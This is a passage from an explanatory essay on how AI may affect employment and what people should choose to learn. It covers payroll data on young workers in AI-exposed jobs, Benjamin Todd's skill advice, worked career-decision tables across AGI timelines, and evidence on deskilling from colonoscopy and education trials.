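| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

There is no sign of mass job losses in these figures, but employment has fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI. It is at 89% of its old level, while employment among their less exposed peers is at 110%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89/110 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

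The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs they have lost. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may consist of people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Suppose each group of occupations starts with 100 young workers, and ten who would have become programmers or accountants take less exposed jobs instead. Employment is then 90 in the more exposed group and 110 in the less exposed group, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Such moves can't explain the whole gap, because young people's total employment fell slightly while employment in every older age group grew.

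The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that among software developers and customer service representatives, employment fell for the youngest workers but held steady or grew for older ones. The brief relies on the same payroll study, so it is not independent confirmation.

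The pattern fits the view that value moves to the tasks AI can't yet do. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge they gain through practice. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on the first kind and rose for experienced workers in those that rely on the second. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work.

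If experienced workers had become the bottleneck, however, their pay should be rising, as in Autor and Thompson's study of expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted rather than base pay. This isn't decisive, because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what some software engineers earn. But a simpler explanation is that experienced workers may be safe for now only because they already have jobs, since a firm that needs fewer people will often stop hiring before it dismisses anyone.

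It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and it follows only firms that survived throughout the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

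Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national survey and did not find it. They compared unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. They chose summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because AI use at work had become widespread. Unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

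The two studies can both be right. A computer science graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job counts as employed in the survey but is absent from the payroll study's count of programmers. Suppose 30 in every 100 graduates would normally enter exposed occupations, and six of them no longer can. If five of those six find other work, unemployment among graduates rises by only one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Those five may still earn less and learn less than they would have in the jobs they wanted.

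This combination also fits several forecasts. If AI is spreading slowly through the economy, it might well affect entry-level jobs first, and the damage might stay there for years. But the same figures would appear early in a rapid takeover, because firms can cut hiring long before AI can replace their experienced staff. The payroll data are better evidence that AI affects some skills sooner than others than of how fast it will reach the rest.

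### Expert scores, small effects

AI's test results suggest that its effects should be much larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks. Gaps in the test and slow adoption may both help explain why the economy has changed so little.

Start with reliability. Suppose a task takes a professional six hours, AI does it for almost nothing, and a person needs an hour to check the result. If half of the AI's results are good enough and the professional redoes the others from scratch, the task takes an average of

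1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 hours

That saves only a third of the time, even though AI does as well as the professional in half of all cases. The professional has to check every result because nobody knows in advance which ones are good.

The saving also applies only to tasks that someone can hand over with complete instructions, and only where the employer actually uses AI. A test like GDPval starts with a defined task. At work, someone first has to notice that a client's problem is really about tax and not about sales, find out what the client wants, and persuade a colleague to supply the figures. Multiplying the three factors gives the time saved in the whole job:

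| Share of AI results good enough | Share of the job made up of such tasks | Share of those tasks for which the employer uses AI | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | One third | 3% |
| 80% | 30% | One third | 6% |
| 80% | 30% | All | 19% |
| 95% | 60% | All | 47% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the first row could describe an economy in which AI matches experts on a test yet hardly affects output. A 3% saving spread over three years is 1% a year, and some of it would go into better work or longer breaks.

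Each view of the future relies on a different column. People who expect slow adoption think the third column will take many years to rise. Narayanan expects the second to stay well below 100%, because people would still do the work between tasks. Those who expect rapid change think better models will raise all three columns at once, since a model that could learn on the job would need fewer instructions and give employers fewer reasons to hold back from using it. Today's small effects are consistent with all of these views. If test scores rose a lot but working time did not change, even after employers had had time to respond, that would count against the view that change will be rapid.

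Even small savings in work time can make it much harder for people to get their first job in a field. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally hires ten graduates a year to replace people who leave. If AI saves 3% of everyone's time and the firm has no extra work to do, it needs three fewer people. It can make that reduction without dismissing anyone by hiring seven graduates that year instead of ten. Graduate hiring then falls by 30%, although total employment falls by only 3%.

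## Choosing what to learn when the date is unknown

People choose what to study years before they can know which forecast is right. A student who starts eight years of medical training in 2027 will finish in 2035. By then AI may do most of a doctor's thinking, or it may still be one of many tools that doctors use.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has published detailed advice for people in this position. He wrote the organization's 2025 guide that discussed bank tellers, and revised it in 2026 as *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*

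### Four tests for a skill

Todd expects a skill to gain value if AI finds it hard, if people need it to put AI to use, if it makes things that people would buy far more of, or if few others can learn it. He suggests looking for skills that meet at least two of these conditions.

Todd mainly uses "hard" to mean messy work that takes years to show results, such as building a company. Nobody can grade an attempt quickly, so AI can't easily learn it by trial and reward. Skills that pass the second test include choosing problems for AI, writing clear instructions, catching AI's errors, computer security and building data centres. Todd's example of a skill that passes only the first test is the work of a tailor from a long line of Neapolitan tailors. AI can't easily copy the suits, but better AI doesn't make them more useful, so he expects the tailor's pay to keep up with average income but not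 outpace it.

For the third test, Todd compares tax returns with taxis. People still file one tax return a year if the price halves, but they took far more taxi rides once apps made them cheap. However, those apps also cut drivers' pay by about 20% while tripling their number. Strong demand may therefore protect jobs better than wages, so the fourth test is important. Almost anyone can become a waiter fairly quickly, but electricians take years to train. He notes that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average, though he doesn't show how much of that gap the data centres caused.

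Todd also wants people to consider what a skill pays now, so he advises most students against retraining as plumbers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers office wages by 11.5% and raises other wages by 33.6% by 2030. A consultant who earns 100 now would then earn about 88, and a plumber who earns 60 now would earn about 80. But nearly 18% of office workers would be unemployed, which cuts the consultant's expected pay to about 73. So Todd's advice is right in the milder scenarios but probably not in this one.

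### Which advice has aged

In 2025 Todd called messy, long tasks "our best bet" for what AI would struggle with most. He pointed out that AI could do only about an hour's work at a time in software engineering. A model released the following February succeeded half the time on tasks involving 12 hours' work. Todd also wrote that models were "still not great at novel conceptual insights", a year before Khanna and his colleagues credited a model with the main ideas of their algorithm. A task's length or originality now looks like weak protection against automation. Messiness looks like stronger protection, because most of the tasks on which AI has improved so much came with clear instructions and a way to check the answer.

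Another of his examples was that AI played Pokémon worse than most seven-year-olds, which the 2026 version changes to ten-year-olds. A weakness this easy to measure is a poor basis for a career, because AI companies can measure it too and train their models to overcome it.

About ten years ago, 80,000 Hours advised people to learn to code. Those who did had a good decade, and the number of American software developers grew by more than half between 2015 and 2024. Todd now thinks spending one or two months learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, while spending several years on it may be worth less.

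His guess that entry-level office jobs would suffer first has held up well, judging by the payroll data on young workers. He suggests avoiding the problem by joining a small, growing organisation or running a side project that gives early practice in managing people.

Todd's main advice is to learn to use AI for real work. This is good advice for the next job, but parts of it will go out of date quickly. Someone who has learned one model's weaknesses has to start again when the next model comes out, and in chess, human partners eventually stopped improving the computer's play. Knowing what is worth doing should stay useful longer than knowing how to phrase a request.

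### A worked decision

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said he considers three scenarios. In one, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2029. In another, bottlenecks delay the automation of research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits, computing power becomes too expensive to keep expanding, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

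Suppose someone can start learning one of two skills at the beginning of 2027. Skill A takes six years to learn and then earns 2 units a year. Skill B takes one year and then earns 1 unit a year. Paid work ends at the start of 2029, 2037 or 2050. The last two columns average the results across the three dates, first with equal odds and then with odds of 80%, 15% and 5%.

| Plan | Work ends in 2029 | Work ends in 2037 | Work ends in 2050 | Equal odds | 80%, 15%, 5% |
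|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn A | 0 | 8 | 34 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Learn B | 1 | 9 | 22 | 10.7 | 3.25 |
| Learn B, then start A in 2029 | 1 | 5 | 31 | 12.3 | 3.1 |

Skill A has the higher total if the scenarios are equally likely. B is narrowly ahead if there is an 80% chance that work ends in 2029. Even a small chance of the long scenario matters a lot, because it has 23 years of work and the short one has two. With those 80% odds, the long scenario has only a 5% chance but adds 1.1 units to B's total, while the short one adds 0.8.

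B is ahead by 1 unit if work ends in 2029 or 2037, and A is ahead by 12 if it ends in 2050. So A is the better choice whenever the chance of 2050 is above 1 in 13, or about 8%, however the rest is divided between the other two dates. Most forecasters put the chance much higher, so for someone who agrees with them, the possibility that AI might arrive soon is not enough reason to avoid long training.

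The length of the training also matters a lot. If A took five years instead of six, it would come out ahead even with the second set of odds, by 3.3 to 3.25. Part-time work during the course would also help A. Todd says that long courses deserve more caution than before. He still thinks that a PhD can be worthwhile for someone who can do useful work along the way, and that most students should finish university.

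Counting every unit equally favours A too much, however. Someone whose work ends in 2029 and who has no savings needs the money far more than someone who has been earning for 20 years. With odds of 60%, 25% and 15%, A wins by 7.1 to 6.15 if all units count the same, but B wins if a unit is worth three times as much to a person whose work ends in 2029. Todd recommends saving more for this reason, so that people depend less on the government to share out the gains from AI. Yet he also doubts that anyone needs to plan an income for 40 years ahead, because he expects either a catastrophe or enormous wealth by then. His second argument depends on how that wealth is shared.

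The third plan in the table earns something in the short scenario and nearly as much as A in the long one, but it does badly if work ends in 2037, when the second course has only just begun to pay. It also depends on noticing in time which scenario is under way, and there might be little warning. In Todd's example, AI can do 0.5% of a job and the share grows eightfold each year, so it does 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly everything after three. The last part of a job may well be harder to automate than the first, which would give people longer to react.

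All three plans assume that every kind of paid work ends on the same date. If A is surgery and B is preparing routine reports, B's income may stop years before A's.

### Influencing the transition itself

For people who want a career that helps society get through the arrival of powerful AI, a scenario matters according to how much they can do before the important decisions are made. A long scenario doesn't count for more just because it contains more years of pay.

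Todd describes two opposing effects. If AGI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each extra person who works on the problem now makes more difference. But someone who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or 100 times as much influence as a new graduate.

Suppose one person's help is worth five times as much if AGI comes soon, and ten years of experience would multiply a graduate's influence by ten but arrive too late in that case. The graduate should then gain the experience unless the chance of AGI coming soon is above 64%. A senior official, whose influence would only double in those ten years, should act now if that chance is above 17%. These figures are illustrative, but they agree with Todd's conclusion that younger people should mostly plan for a somewhat later date and established people can concentrate on the early one.

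Todd thinks people who aren't engineers can do this work too. Organisations in the field told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people who could manage operations and communications, and he says some people have moved into such jobs within months.

### Losing and gaining ability

A six-year course is worth less if its graduates lose the skill by relying on AI. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a 2025 study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely to spot adenomas. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of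 patients.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
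| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. A fall as large as the one in the 2025 study is just outside the trial's 95% confidence interval for each group, so the trial provides some evidence against a fall that large. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and most of the Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations each. Years of use might have a larger effect.

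*AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a trial with 1,000 Turkish high school students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did much better on the practice problems, then scored 17% worse once they lost access to it. They had probably been asking it for answers and copying them.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research for Stanford University in November. They found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one study of an online mathematics course, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot, compared with problems that relied on graphs. They also did worse on the problems they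 could paste when tested under supervision. In another study, American students who used chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI.

The longest-lasting gains that Walker and colleagues describe had persisted for about a week. This neither supports nor rules out the hope that AI tutors will take a year off a six-year course. Other summaries are more enthusiastic, but Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit found serious flaws in this kind of research. Microsoft (2025) recommends that students master the basics of a subject before using AI to study it, which fits the Turkish result.

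The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 how AI would change people's abilities in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People get better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | not reported | 36.9% |
| People get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

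These answers don't settle whether people will keep their own abilities, because someone who solves problems better with AI and worse without it could count as either improving or declining. If Imas is right that demand for personal work will grow, and most of the panel is right that people will get worse at relationships, people who are good at relationships will be scarcer and probably better paid.

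### Pay, judgement and enjoyment

People learn things for pay, to judge what AI produces, or for their own sake. One skill can serve all three purposes. An accountant earns a living from accounting, a charity trustee uses it to question a budget that AI drafted, and a few people study it because they enjoy it.

Judging AI's work takes more than general knowledge about AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. In another, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently couldn't tell when to trust it. People who want to judge AI's work probably need to know the subject well and keep practising it without help, for example by reaching a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

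The views about timing and value rank the three purposes differently. This is a rough ranking of where an extra year of learning would do most good:

| If this view is right | For pay | For judging AI's work | For its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most cognitive work by about 2030 | Third: few skills have time to pay off | First: people make the main decisions about AI before then | Second: the enjoyment outlasts the job |
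| It takes decades | First: long training pays off | Second: experts check more and more AI work | Third: these skills can wait |
| Value moves to tasks AI can't do | First: scarce skills earn most | Second: checking may be one of them | Third: enjoyment doesn't make a skill scarce |
| Pay depends on the cost of a machine | Third: training may add little to pay | Second: citizens need it to protect their share | First: it doesn't depend on wages |
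| Buyers want a person | First: care and performance earn money | Third: buyers aren't paying for checks | Second: many of these skills are also enjoyable |
| Institutions keep roles for people | Second: a licence still brings income | First: the roles depend on it | Third: institutions don't need it |

The fifth row needs some caution. Todd points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it is cheaper and easier. A violinist who also loves playing would lose less if the bookings stopped.

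Savings also affect the choice. Someone who expects AI to do most human cognitive work by 2030 but has no savings still needs a skill that pays the rent in 2028.
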